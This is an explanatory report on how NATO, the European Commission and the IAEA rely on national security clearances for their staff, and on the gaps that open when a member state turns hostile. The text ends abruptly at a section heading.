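# Security clearances in international organisations when a member state turns hostile

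## Security clearances and the states that issue them

A personnel security clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Governments issue clearances to their own officials, soldiers and contractors, and to their citizens who work for international organisations. NATO and the EU institutions mostly leave the investigation of an employee to her parent state, meaning the state whose nationality she holds. The parent state issues the clearance, and the organisation accepts it.

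That works while the members trust one another's governments. Suppose that in 2026 the other members come to believe that one government has begun passing the organisation's documents to a rival. An analyst at the organisation's headquarters is a citizen of that country. Her TOP SECRET clearance is valid for several more years, and nobody has complained about her work. Can the organisation still rely on her clearance?

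The same question would arise, with more at stake, in a joint AI project, where several states would pool money, computing power and staff to build advanced AI under common control. Some staff would have access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere.

### What a clearance is

In 1983 the US Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that refitted nuclear-armed Trident submarines. He had convictions for assault and a gun offence, had not declared two earlier convictions, and had spoken of past trouble with drink. He lost his job as a result, and the dispute over who could review the refusal reached the US Supreme Court in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Court's description of clearances also applies well outside the United States. The justices wrote that a clearance is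 an attempt to predict what a person will do, including under compulsion, and not a judgment on character. Quoting an earlier case, they called this prediction "an inexact science at best". They added that the grounds for refusal can be unrelated to conduct, as when someone has close relatives in a hostile country.

The example of the relatives applies to the analyst. When a parent state turns hostile, most of its citizens on the organisation's staff will suddenly have close relatives in a hostile country, through nothing they did. Although the analyst is the same person as before, the prediction about her was always partly about what other people could make her do, and that part has changed.

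*Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (UK government, 2021) describes a clearance as an assessment of the person at the time of the vetting. Officials then rely on that assessment for years.

The European Commission's security rules, *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015), define a security investigation as a procedure for obtaining an assurance that "nothing adverse is known" that would bar the person from a clearance. That assurance covers only what the authorities of one member state know. If those authorities looked carelessly, or found something and kept quiet about it, the certificate reads the same.

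### Levels, checks and access

Governments grade secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. The usual grades, in ascending order, are RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Both the British guidance and the Commission's rules require a clearance for CONFIDENTIAL and above. Vetting, the investigation behind a clearance, is more thorough at higher levels. Britain is the example here because the UK government's *National security vetting* lists the checks at every level. The table shows three of those levels, with the access and processing times that the government gives for international work.

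| British level | International access | Main checks | Usual time | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | None | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Security Check | Up to SECRET | Also spent convictions, credit history and Security Service records; an interview only in exceptional cases | About a month | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
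| Developed Vetting | Up to TOP SECRET | Also a full review of finances (a partner's included), a detailed interview, and interviews with referees | Three to six months | After 7 years |

A clearance is only one condition for seeing classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, a person sees only what her job requires, however high her clearance. The European Commission also requires a security briefing and, from CONFIDENTIAL upwards, an access authorisation, which is its own decision to let a cleared person see information up to a given level. The Commission "may" grant the authorisation after a favourable finding by the parent state, but it cannot do so after an unfavourable one that the state has confirmed. A government can therefore block a citizen's access but cannot oblige the Commission to grant it.

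In each member state, the organisation deals with a national security authority. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) describes this as the authority with ultimate responsibility for protecting the classified information that countries exchange. Several international organisations and bilateral agreements require every participating state to have one. Often the same office also grants and revokes clearances. In Britain, the Cabinet Office is the national security authority, but separate vetting authorities decide individual cases, and the Cabinet Office cannot overturn their decisions.

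### Aftercare

Vetting predictions become less reliable over time, so governments keep monitoring the people they have cleared, which they call aftercare. The UK government acknowledges in *Aftercare and existing clearances* that vetting alone does not guarantee future reliability, and it requires clearance holders to report a new partner, a change of nationality or an arrest. At the higher levels, they must also report a large change in their finances. Holders of Developed Vetting complete a security appraisal every year. Anyone worried about a cleared colleague can report the concern, anonymously if they prefer.

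When a clearance holder works for an international organisation, her government is not there to see how she behaves. The UK government therefore makes the employer responsible for her continuing security and depends on the organisation's security office to report anything adverse. In turn, the Commission's rules require its security staff to notify her state's national security authority if they learn that an authorised employee poses a risk.

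Reporting employees' conduct to their parent state makes sense when that state is friendly, since the organisation sees the conduct and the state holds the records. If the state is hostile, the organisation would be disclosing its employees' debts and troubles to the government with the most reason to exploit them.

### Employees and seconded staff

Staff at the same international headquarters can have quite different relationships with their governments. A direct employee has a contract with the organisation and owes her duties to it. A seconded official remains an employee of her government, which posts her to the organisation for a time and expects her back.

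An international organisation must request vetting for its direct employees. A British citizen cannot apply for her own clearance, and the UK government considers a request only if the job has a confirmed need for clearance and a security agreement or similar understanding covers it. A defence organisation such as NATO submits the request through an account on the British vetting system. A non-defence body such as the European Space Agency writes to the Cabinet Office, which forwards the papers to the Foreign Office. This procedure does not apply to seconded civil servants. At the European Commission, a seconded national expert must present a valid clearance before taking up a post that requires one, and her authorisation lasts no longer than the assignment.

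When trust breaks down, a seconded official is a more obvious worry than a direct employee, because her career lies with the government that the other members now distrust. She is also easier to remove, because she has a job to return to when the secondment ends. A direct employee may have spent twenty years abroad and have no wish to serve the government at home. She could lose her livelihood if removed, and under the Commission's rules she can appeal against the loss of her authorisation.

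### Why vetting has stayed national

An employer with a competent personnel office can do a fair part of this work. British employers already run the baseline checks, and credit agencies sell financial histories. But an employer cannot buy the records that police and intelligence services keep. From the Security Check upwards, British vetting includes a search of the files of the Security Service (MI5), the domestic intelligence agency. It also covers spent convictions, which are older convictions that a person need not normally declare. If a foreign service once tried to recruit the analyst, or if her brother's business partner is an intelligence officer, her own country's files are the most likely place to find it.

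Those files contain little about people who have lived elsewhere, which limits how well even a capable state can vet them. The UK government will vet foreigners for NATO contracts only if they work for a UK-based contractor and have lived in the country for the past five years, and it warns that cases with too little British residence may take longer. An international organisation would have this problem with nearly all of its recruits. It would have no files of its own on them and would have to ask the states where they had lived.

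The parent state also has powers over the person that no outside employer has. It can prosecute her for betraying secrets and compel police forces and public offices to produce what they know about her. It can also require her to attend an interview in person. According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, applicants who live overseas must normally return to Britain for the interview. An organisation that catches an employee leaking can dismiss her and ask a government to prosecute her.

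At NATO, staff members can lose their appointments if their parent state withdraws their security clearance. The NATO Appeals Board ruled in January 2014 that a dismissal on that ground stays lawful even if the state later restores the clearance, according to a note by Van Achter for the law firm Elegis.

Intelligence services are also reluctant to open their files, even to the people a decision affects, because the contents can expose an informant or a method of surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) dealt with a complaint from a man who had failed Developed Vetting. MI5 told him in January 2019 that it had refused him on vetting grounds only and could not discuss the reasons. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Home Office v Mr Mohammed Shah* (2025), an immigration officer who had lost his clearance, and his job with it, alleged sex discrimination. The Home Office answered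 that it had national security reasons, which it did not share with him. Special advocates, lawyers who may see the secret evidence but may not discuss it with the person they represent, took part on his behalf.

These cases are only indirect evidence about dealings between states, because a government that withholds its reasons from a citizen might still share them with an ally. The Commission's rules are more direct evidence. They require the parent state to send its "overall assessment" of the investigation. If the assessment is unfavourable, the Commission may ask for clarification, which the parent state can provide as far as its own law allows. The Commission has no right to see the basis for a favourable assessment.

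The Court in *Egan* also thought that an outside body could not determine "an acceptable margin of error" in judging the risk, and it cited an earlier ruling that the agency head responsible for protecting the secrets should have the final say on whom to trust with them. This is persuasive within one government, because the agency that makes the mistake also suffers for it. In an international organisation, the parent state chooses how much error to tolerate when it vets the analyst, but if it chooses badly, much of the loss falls on other countries whose documents she reads.

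### Four kinds of defection

In writing about espionage, "defector" usually means a person who changes sides, but here a defecting member is a state that leaves the organisation on hostile terms, or stays in it while working for a rival of the other members. Four situations fit this definition, and they cause different problems for people who already hold clearances.

Formal withdrawal is the most visible kind of break between a member state and an organisation. The government announces a departure date or leaves without notice, so the other members know when to stop sending it documents. Its citizens on the staff remain in their posts, however, with clearances issued by a state that no longer belongs to the system under which the other members agreed to accept them.

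A government may instead remain a member while serving a rival. It keeps its seat and its vote, and its national security authority goes on issuing clearances that the other members are supposed to honour. The government does not announce the change. The other members may only suspect it, or may have proof that they cannot present without revealing how they got it. This is probably the hardest situation to handle by rule, because a rule needs an event to trigger it.

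A change of regime, whether by coup, revolution or election, can replace a trusted government with one that has other loyalties. Clearances issued before the change may rest on honest vetting, and some holders may oppose the new rulers. But the new rulers inherit the vetting files, which contain what people disclosed to a government they had reason to trust. A full British investigation, for example, covers a person's debts and their partner's finances and includes a long private interview.

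The last kind of hostility is directed at a single fellow member, while the state remains a reliable ally to most of the organisation. Most members will trust its clearances as much as before, but the targeted country will not want that state's citizens to have access to its secrets. The members therefore disagree about whether the state has defected at all.

One of these situations can turn into another. A new regime might stay in the organisation for some years, help a rival, and then leave. For the analyst, the order of events matters a great deal. If her government was still loyal when it vetted her, the investigation was probably honest, and the doubt concerns what has happened to her since. If it had already changed sides, it may have cleared her because it wanted her in that post. A notice of withdrawal does not settle which is true, since a government can turn hostile long before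 it leaves.

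## How NATO relies on clearances issued by its members

Suppose the analyst works for NATO, which offered her the job at the start of 2023. NATO grades its secrets much as governments do, and her post requires access up to the highest grade, COSMIC TOP SECRET. The alliance's security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, sets the principles for granting that access, and NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (AC/35-D/2000-REV8, 2020) sets the procedure. The directive binds the member states as well as NATO's own offices.

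Neither text appears to have a successor. Bulgaria's State Commission on Information Security (DKSI) still lists both versions among NATO's security rules.

The directive aims for "an agreed standard of confidence" in the loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability of everyone who sees NATO information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Each member applies this jointly agreed standard alone, to its own citizens.

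### The job offer

NATO decides for itself whether a post needs a clearance, and at what level. The directive leaves this mainly to managers, on the ground that they generally know best what the holder will have to read. Managers reconsider the level whenever the holder's clearance comes up for renewal or someone new takes the post.

The analyst's offer depends on her getting the clearance. NATO warns in its recruitment notices that candidates with a conditional offer sometimes have to pay their national security authority an administrative fee for the clearance.

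NATO's security office then sends that authority a one-page request with her name, date and place of birth, nationality, the clearance level required and the reason for asking. If she already holds a suitable clearance from an earlier government job, the authority can simply confirm it. NATO must ask again if she starts work more than 12 months after a new clearance was issued, or if she has spent 12 months outside NATO and government employment.

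The analyst's contract and clearance expire at different times. In one vacancy notice, NATO offers direct recruits three years, with the possibility of an indefinite contract afterwards. A seconded official also gets three years, which can be extended to a maximum of six in the post if her government agrees. NATO recruits seconded staff only with their governments' agreement. A COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance lasts up to seven years, so it can outlast a whole secondment. The analyst is a direct recruit. Her first contract ends in 2026 and her clearance in 2030, so NATO has to decide about her contract well before her clearance is due for renewal.

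### The investigation

The analyst's parent state investigates her, with her knowledge and consent where its law provides for them. The directive lists 14 matters for the state to consider. Some concern her conduct: espionage, terrorism or sabotage, membership of a group that seeks to overthrow a member's government by unlawful means, criminal convictions, lies told during vetting, and serious or repeated breaches of security rules. Others concern her circumstances, such as heavy debt, unexplained wealth, drug or alcohol abuse, or an illness that could impair her judgement. The state must also consider whether foreign intelligence services could put pressure on her, directly or through relatives and close associates. Where national law allows, it may also take her family members into account.

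Investigators must cover a period that depends on the clearance level. For CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET, they cover at least the last five years, or the time since the applicant turned eighteen if that is shorter. She completes a questionnaire, and they verify her identity and nationality and search security, criminal and police records. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, they cover at least ten years, with the same exception for young applicants. The minimum drops to seven years if they interview both the applicant and people who can give an unbiased view of her. At this level, they also check her finances, education, employment and any military service.

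These are minimum standards for vetting, and they do not determine the decision. Debts or a vulnerable spouse need not prevent a clearance if the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability are otherwise undisputed. A second nationality, even of a country outside NATO, does not prevent a clearance either if the authority is satisfied that there is no conflict of loyalty. Two governments could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same file and both comply with the directive.

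If the investigators cannot cover part of the analyst's life, they must compensate by other means, which "may" include asking the countries where she has lived or worked. If she studied for four years in another member state, the authorities there could probably supply useful records, but it is up to her own government to ask for them.

Two of the criteria work badly when the parent state is itself hostile. Contact with a threatening foreign intelligence service counts against an applicant unless it was an authorised part of her official duties. The government that authorised a former official's contact is normally the one that later vets her. The criterion on pressure also concerns foreign services, so a government applying it has no reason to ask whether its own intelligence service could pressure the analyst through her parents, who live within its reach.

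The directive does allow a member to investigate people of other nationalities within its jurisdiction, if its own law permits, so a country other than the analyst's own might be able to do the vetting. NATO's industrial security rules provide for a member to clear another member's citizen in this way, but those rules are for contractors, and the analyst is on NATO's staff.

### What NATO receives

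When the investigation is over, the parent state sends NATO a one-page confirmation, for which the directive includes a template. The form gives the analyst's name, date and place of birth, and nationality, and names the government that cleared her. It declares her suitable to be entrusted with information up to a stated level, in accordance with NATO regulations. It ends with an expiry date, the authority's name and contact details, and a signature or stamp where national practice requires one.

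The form has no field for the findings. It does not show which checks the authority made, how many years they covered, whether anyone interviewed the analyst's referees, or what doubts the authority considered and set aside. It has a line for remarks, but a government can leave it blank.

The national authority sends the confirmation to the NATO body through official channels, and the applicant carries it by hand only in exceptional circumstances. This makes it harder for applicants to forge their own papers, but it doesn't stop a government from issuing a genuine form after a false investigation. NATO inspects how its members apply the security rules, but the form contains no information that NATO could use to question an individual case.

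Much of NATO's own part in the clearance process is correspondence. At the NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA), the holder of one security post mainly starts, renews and cancels clearances, registers the mail and writes to national authorities.

Officials whom members assign to their NATO delegations need the same kind of confirmation, as do people attending a single meeting or course that covers information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. NATO therefore relies on parent states to vouch for many people who are not NATO staff.

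### Why a clearance gives no right of access

Even with the confirmation, the analyst can read classified information under the directive only if she needs it for her job, has had a security briefing, and has acknowledged her responsibilities in writing or in some equally binding way. The heads of NATO bodies authorise access within their own areas. As at the European Commission, her government can block her access but cannot force NATO to grant it.

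As soon as NATO distrusts a member state, it can stop giving sensitive papers to an analyst from that state. It needs neither the state's consent nor a finding against the analyst. It also need not reveal how it came to distrust her government, which matters when the evidence is itself secret.

The need-to-know rule was made for a different purpose, however, and is awkward to use for this one because it depends on a person's duties. If the analyst's job is to assess the rival's missile forces, she needs the reports on those forces as much as she did before, and NATO would probably have to change her duties to justify withholding the reports. The directive makes managers responsible for applying the rule to their staff. They would have to do so for each document, perhaps without knowing the reason, and the analyst would notice if her daily reading suddenly shrank.

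NATO can also, in a few situations, let someone see secrets without the usual clearance:

- A person whose clearance is still in progress may work on an interim one, if her parent state finds no apparent risk and its law allows it.
- Someone with a lower clearance may take up a post provisionally while the higher one is in progress.
- An officer of one-star rank or the civilian equivalent may authorise one-time access to specific items one level above a person's clearance.
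- An interpreter without the right clearance, even one from outside NATO, may work with specific items up to COSMIC TOP SECRET if the task requires a native speaker and the head of the body has a compelling written justification.
- In wartime, rising international tension or a comparable emergency, the head of a NATO body may admit a person without the required clearance. The access must be absolutely necessary, and there must be no reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability.

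In the last two cases, NATO officials give a person access to secrets on their own judgement. The directive treats both as exceptions and requires a record of each. The emergency rule establishes that the head of a NATO body can sometimes judge a person's loyalty without a certificate from her government. It would be a stretch to apply that rule to an analyst whose hostile government had just revoked her clearance, because another rule requires NATO to exclude her.

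### Monitoring by NATO

Once the analyst is at work, the directive makes the employing body responsible for countering the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. Managers are expected to notice and deal with troubling behaviour. Technical controls on sensitive areas and computer systems should reveal unauthorised activity. Cleared staff, particularly those with COSMIC TOP SECRET clearances, must report changes in their personal circumstances.

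NATO employs specialists in personnel security and counter-intelligence. It has advertised for a personnel security officer to develop expertise in every stage of a clearance, from the first request to investigations and aftercare. A counter-intelligence post at NSPA involves detecting and investigating threats and working with the NATO Office of Security, the host state's security services and, where necessary, national security authorities. NATO can therefore learn a good deal about an employee without going through her parent state, but it has no power to decide on her clearance based on what it learns.

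### Renewal

A CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET clearance is valid for up to ten years and a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance for up to seven. Before the analyst's clearance expires in 2030, she completes a new questionnaire. NATO checks her answers against its own security and personnel records, then sends her national security authority the questionnaire, the results of the check and details of her security record. When it hired her, NATO sent the authority little more than her name and the clearance level required, but the renewal file includes several years of its observations about her.

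When someone who works at NATO headquarters in Brussels has her clearance renewed, the directive provides for Belgium, as the host state, to search its national records. It provides for other NATO countries where she has lived to do the same. They search at the request of her parent state, which reviews whatever they send and gives NATO its decision.

After the analyst has spent seven years in Brussels, the Belgian authorities may well know more about her recent life than her own government does. If her government never asks them, or ignores a worrying answer, the directive gives NATO no automatic way to learn what they know. NATO's security staff might hear something through their own contacts with the Belgian services, but only if the Belgians volunteered it.

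For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the authority may interview the analyst again. If it needs a more detailed investigation, it should also interview at least two people who can judge her without bias. It should consider doing so even without that need when someone has to renew more than once during an unbroken stay abroad. This partly addresses the problem that a parent state has less recent information about an expatriate, although the wording lets the authority decide.

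In *ISCR Case No. 14-05067*, Foreman (2015), an administrative judge in the US Department of Defense, had to decide whether an American scientist who had worked for NATO since 2002 could keep his clearance. When the scientist applied in June 2013, he disclosed four warnings for security lapses. He had twice left restricted documents in an unlocked drawer, once left a safe for classified papers open, and once emailed himself an attachment that turned out to contain restricted information. A few months later, he made a similar mistake with another email, which the NATO firewall blocked.

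NATO's security manager, a retired Royal Air Force policeman with 22 years at the alliance, testified that he did not consider the scientist a security risk. The judge, Foreman, could weigh this opinion but was not bound by it. He observed that NATO had treated the earlier lapses "informally and somewhat casually", but held that this did not make them less serious. He renewed the clearance because the scientist had changed his habits over the previous two years. His test was whether access was clearly consistent with the national interest, meaning that of the United States. For an ally in good standing, the national interest usually coincides with NATO's.

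The case also showed that the security files NATO kept on its employees, which national investigators could inspect, could be incomplete. NATO removed incidents from an employee's file after three years and kept the records in its security office. Under that rule, the scientist's file in June 2013 would have shown only one of his six lapses up to then. The American authorities knew of three others because he had listed them. The 2020 directive may have fixed this problem, since it requires NATO to send details of the employee's security record for the whole period under review.

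Two and a half years passed between his application and the decision, and he went on working in a classified environment. Delays like this are why the directive has a rule for clearances that expire before the renewal is complete. NATO must ask the parent state for an extension or a temporary clearance if that state's law permits one, or it may let the employee keep her access. She can keep it only if the parent state confirms that the renewal is still in progress and the employing body is willing to accept the risk. That body must also review the decision every six months, each time checking with the national authority that the renewal is still in progress.

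The directive sets no limit on the number of these reviews. A defecting member could leave the analyst's renewal unfinished for years, replying twice a year that it was still in progress, and she could keep her access for as long as NATO accepted the risk. The member could also end her access by not replying, because NATO may continue it only while her government confirms that the renewal is under way.

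### Adverse information

Suppose that in 2025, before anyone doubts her government, the analyst's manager learns that she has run up large gambling debts. NATO must report the concern to the authority that issued her clearance, which decides whether she keeps it. If the authority suspends or revokes the clearance, it must tell NATO immediately. NATO must then cut off her access to classified information, remind her that she must still protect what she has already seen, and notify anyone to whom it has confirmed her clearance.

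Under the directive, NATO has no say in a revocation. An employee can lose her job if her government revokes her clearance or refuses to renew it. Van Achter concludes that the only remedy for someone who wrongfully loses a clearance seems to be to apply to NATO for reintegration and, if NATO refuses, to appeal to the NATO Administrative Tribunal.

A case at NATO's maritime headquarters in Northwood, near London, shows how NATO and a member state divided the work of security when they trusted each other. According to Libertad Digital's *La OTAN apartó a un comandante español por un romance* (2026), which relies on British press reports and the court documents they cite, a Spanish naval officer began a relationship in October 2024 with a British-Polish woman born in the Soviet Union. He brought her to a Christmas event at the base that December. NATO opened a security investigation in the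 first half of 2025, and Spain then opened its own. The officer lost his Spanish clearance, then his access to the base, and returned to Spain that year.

The woman denies being a Russian agent, and neither investigation is reported to have found evidence that she was one. *Alerta por espionaje en la OTAN* (Muñoz and Castro, 2026) cites Spanish defence and navy sources who confirm the withdrawal but insist that nothing could be proved. The directive did not require proof that she was an agent, because it treats vulnerability to pressure through a close associate as a security concern in its own right. Libertad Digital also relays a report that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, questioned the woman for about two hours in St Petersburg about the officer and the NATO investigation. If the report is accurate, this is the kind of approach the criterion is meant to anticipate, whatever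 her intentions.

Spain had as much reason as NATO to worry about a Russian connection. If the officer had come from a state that was secretly helping Russia, his government could have kept his clearance valid despite NATO's information, which would also have revealed whom NATO was watching. NATO could still have kept secrets from him under the need-to-know rule.

### Ministers, members of parliament and judges

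The people who direct the parent state may never go through the clearance process. The directive lets each country decide under its own law whether senior government officials, such as heads of state and government, ministers, members of parliament and judges, need a clearance for access. They must still receive a security briefing and have a need to know. The national security authority can be consulted if there is doubt about whether an official needs a clearance.

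Ministers are probably exempt from vetting because few democracies would let a security service veto someone whom voters or parliament had put in office. As a result, an analyst may need to have ten years of her life examined before she sees a NATO document that her defence minister can read after a briefing.

If a party with close ties to a rival wins an election in a member state, national law may entitle its ministers to receive NATO secrets without vetting, so vetting would not detect a minister who serves the rival. The ministers may also gain authority over the office that vets everyone else. The other members can still withhold information on the grounds that the new ministers do not need it.

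### Where the procedure assumes good faith

The directive has no procedure for questioning the trustworthiness of a government that confirms a clearance. A separate security agreement among the members has a denunciation clause, but it applies only to states that leave. The table shows what NATO accepts from the parent state without verification at each step.

| Step | Who decides | What NATO takes on trust |
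|---|---|---|
| Setting the post's level | NATO | Nothing |
| Investigation | Parent state | It makes the required checks and asks other countries about years spent abroad |
| Granting the clearance | Parent state | It gives weight to the other members' secrets as well as its own |
| Confirmation | Parent state | A real investigation lies behind the form |
| Access to particular information | NATO | Nothing beyond the clearance itself |
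| Reporting of concerns | NATO | The parent state will not exploit or pass on what NATO reports |
| Renewal | Parent state | It asks the host state for its records and acts on the answer |
| Access after expiry | NATO, if the parent state confirms that renewal is in progress | The renewal really is in progress |
| Suspension or revocation | Parent state | It acts when there is good reason, and only then |
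| Access for senior officials | Parent state, under its own law | Its leaders are not themselves working for a rival |

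## Who checks staff at the EU institutions, the IAEA and similar bodies

If the analyst had joined the European Commission instead of NATO, her own government would still have investigated her, but the Commission would then have made its own formal decision on her access. The *Personnel Security* chapter of Commission Decision 2015/444 gives that decision to the Commission Security Authority, an office inside the Commission. The access authorisation it issues has its own expiry date, and the analyst could appeal if she lost it.

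The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects chemical plants, have had rival governments among their members from the start. They rely much less on what a recruit's own government thinks of her to protect their secrets.

### From questionnaire to authorisation

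Heads of department at the Commission identify the posts that require access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. When the analyst is about to take one, the Commission's Security Authority sends her a questionnaire from the national security authority of her parent state. She cannot have the post unless she consents in writing to the investigation. The Security Authority forwards her answers to the national authority, along with any relevant information it already has about her. No other office at the Commission may deal with national authorities about clearances, so her manager cannot contact the vetting office in her capital about a delay.

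A dual national's parent state is the one under whose nationality the Commission appointed her. If it appointed an Italian-Maltese citizen as an Italian, Italy vets her. The Decision has no provision for moving her file to Malta if Italy turned hostile, although Malta might know her just as well.

Most kinds of staff can obtain an authorisation. The European Commission allows officials, temporary agents and contract agents to access CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET information on the same conditions, according to its *Categories of staff who may have access to CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL*. Trainees are never allowed access, and agency workers and contractors' staff on its premises need a special exception.

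European Commissioners need no authorisation because their access comes with the office, and they only receive a briefing. Each member state nominates one commissioner, so a defecting state's nominee could read secrets without vetting, much as its ministers could at NATO, unless the other governments or the European Parliament blocked the appointment.

### How far the Commission can depart from the national finding

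After a favourable finding, the Commission is formally free to authorise the analyst for up to five years or to decline, and the Decision does not list the grounds for declining. The Commission could presumably refuse her because it distrusts the government that vetted her, without alleging anything against her personally. If she appealed, it would have to defend a refusal based on her nationality, which could be awkward if its evidence against her government were secret.

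The Decision is less flexible about seconded national experts, the staff closest to their governments. Once an expert has presented her national clearance, the Security Authority "will grant" an authorisation at the equivalent level. Read literally, this means the Authority cannot refuse. The Commission could still decline the secondment, or give the expert work that requires no access to classified information.

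If the finding is unfavourable, the Commission must inform the analyst, who may ask for a hearing. If her government confirms the finding, the Commission must accept it, even if it comes with little explanation or the Commission suspects that the government is punishing her for her politics.

The Commission can grant access before the national finding only in exceptional circumstances, and only temporarily, while the full investigation is under way. It must first consult the parent state, and preliminary checks must have found nothing adverse. Temporary access lasts six months at most, cannot be repeated and never extends to TOP SECRET.

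The procedure is similar when a state withdraws its assurance about someone who already has an authorisation. The Commission may ask the state why. Once the state confirms the adverse information, the Commission must withdraw the authorisation and keep the person out of any post where they could see classified information or endanger security. The Decision sets no deadline for the confirmation and leaves open whether the person can keep reading classified information in the meantime.

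The Decision is also vague about what happens when the Commission itself discovers a problem. The Commission has its own counter-intelligence staff, so it may well hear of a risk before the parent state does. The Decision requires it to notify the national authority. Employees have a right to be heard about decisions to "withdraw or suspend" an authorisation, but the Decision does not expressly empower the Commission to make such a decision on its own information. In practice, the Commission could probably achieve much the same result by changing the employee's duties, as NATO could.

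Authorised staff must report suspicious approaches to the Security Authority at once. The analyst might reasonably hesitate to report an approach from her own country's intelligence service, as journalists reported in 2025 that Hungarian officials in Brussels had received. If the Commission concluded that the approach had made her a security risk, the Decision would require it to tell the national authority of the same government.

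### When the parent state does not answer

The Commission reviews authorisations every five years. It sends the national authority a renewal request with a new questionnaire. If it has received no adverse information after two months, it may extend the existing authorisation by up to 12 months. If the authority has still given no opinion when the extension ends, the Commission must move the employee to duties that require no authorisation.

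NATO's rule, by contrast, allows access to continue indefinitely if the parent state keeps confirming that the renewal is in progress. To keep an agent in place at the Commission, a defecting member would only have to issue a favourable opinion. If it wanted a citizen out, it could withhold its opinion, and she would lose her access after about a year with no accusation to answer.

She would not necessarily lose her job, since the Decision provides for other duties. But some careers consist almost entirely of classified work.

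The Commission accepts a valid authorisation from any other EU institution, body or agency, so an employee who moves between them does not have to be vetted again. If the national investigation was careless or dishonest, each new employer may rely on it until the authorisation comes up for renewal.

### Appeals

An employee who loses her access may have two decisions to challenge, in two legal systems. The parent state's law governs the national investigation, its results and any appeal against them. The Commission's decision falls under the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment rules for its officials. To challenge that decision, she first files a complaint with the Commission, normally within three months. If the Commission rejects it, she can go to the EU's General Court.

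The second route is safer for a person whose government has turned against her, but it covers only what the Commission did. She could argue that the Commission refused her a hearing, or withdrew her authorisation before the state had confirmed its information. She would have more trouble challenging the substance of the decision, because a confirmed finding binds the Commission. To overturn the finding, she would have to use the hostile government's own procedures.

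### The 2022 proposal for common rules

Each EU institution has its own information-security rules, and some small bodies have none. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a single regulation for all of them, COM(2022) 119. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, having different sets of rules duplicates work and makes member states more likely to misunderstand the rules or fail to comply. The Commission had consulted the national security authorities and did not propose to take vetting away from them. It budgeted for only two new posts, both to run the secretariat of a coordination group.

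An annex to the proposal, *Procedures for managing the authorisation to access European Union classified information* (2022), would still change the balance between the institutions and the parent state.

| Situation | Decision 2015/444 | 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The institution learns of a risk | It must notify the parent state; no express power to act first | It must notify the parent state, and may suspend access or withdraw the authorisation |
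| The parent state withdraws its assurance | The institution may ask for clarification, and must withdraw the authorisation once the state confirms | The institution must withdraw the authorisation |
| A seconded expert arrives with a valid clearance | The Commission "will" authorise access | The institution "may" authorise access |
| Temporary access before the investigation ends | After consulting the parent state, subject to preliminary checks | Only if the parent state has itself made a preliminary check |

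The first and third changes would help an institution against a government that protects an agent. It could cut off a suspect employee immediately, whatever her government thought, and could turn away a seconded official whose papers were in order. The second change would make it easier for a government to remove a loyal employee, because a single notice would be enough. The annex also drops the express right to a hearing and leaves such matters to each institution's internal rules.

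These provisions may not survive. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and the member governments, which sit in the Council, have been rewriting the personnel chapter and its annex. The record of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists five drafts of them between May and December 2025. The Council's Security Committee examined another draft in March 2026. The agenda for that meeting, the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026), also included an exchange of views on how member states cooperate in vetting. The Council then listed 29 and 30 June as possible dates for finalising the chapter.

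The result of that meeting is not public. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of proceedings of the meeting of the Council Security Committee* (2026), dated 27 July, has restricted distribution. Even if the committee settled the chapter, the regulation was still some way from adoption. In June 2026 the legislative tracker BILL listed it as awaiting the European Parliament's first-reading position. As proposed, it would apply only about two years after entering into force, so if it were adopted at the end of 2026, Decision 2015/444 would continue to apply to the Commission's staff until around the start of 2029.

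The Council has made faster progress on its own new security rules, which will replace a 2013 decision. In November 2025 its secretariat asked the governments to endorse a text, and lawyers and linguists were due to finalise the wording in May 2026. The public version of the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) contains only a two-page covering note, because the rules have been deleted.

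### Hiring at the IAEA

The IAEA's published terms of employment describe checks by the employer rather than the national clearances that NATO relies on. The vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) says that candidates under serious consideration "may be subject to reference and background checks" and makes the appointment conditional on a satisfactory medical report. Neither the IAEA's founding Statute nor its standard inspection agreement with states requires an inspector to hold a clearance from her own government.

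A candidate does not need a security clearance from her government to become an IAEA inspector, though she would need one for a classified post at NATO. Her government may still vet her before encouraging her to apply, and the IAEA could ask for further checks for an unusual post.

According to the IAEA's outline of its recruitment process, the hiring division reviews applications first, and a panel then interviews candidates. In *Information on the processing of personal data for applicants*, the agency promises not to request political opinions or religious and philosophical beliefs. That is ordinary good practice for an employer, but it rules out some of what a loyalty investigation covers, such as an applicant's links to subversive groups.

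The IAEA's checks are therefore less likely than a national investigation to detect a spy. References and a background check can expose an invented degree or a concealed dismissal, but without a government's files, the IAEA is unlikely to learn that an intelligence service has recruited a candidate.

The IAEA's membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China and Iran, probably explains the arrangement. A Russian certificate of loyalty would not reassure Washington about a Russian inspector, and might make it more suspicious. The agency instead asks staff to be loyal to the agency itself. In a recruitment brochure, the IAEA (2015) described its staff as international civil servants who owe allegiance solely to the agency and must not accept instructions from any government. But the agency has no means comparable to a state's for finding out who is breaking this duty.

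### What protects nuclear secrets at the IAEA

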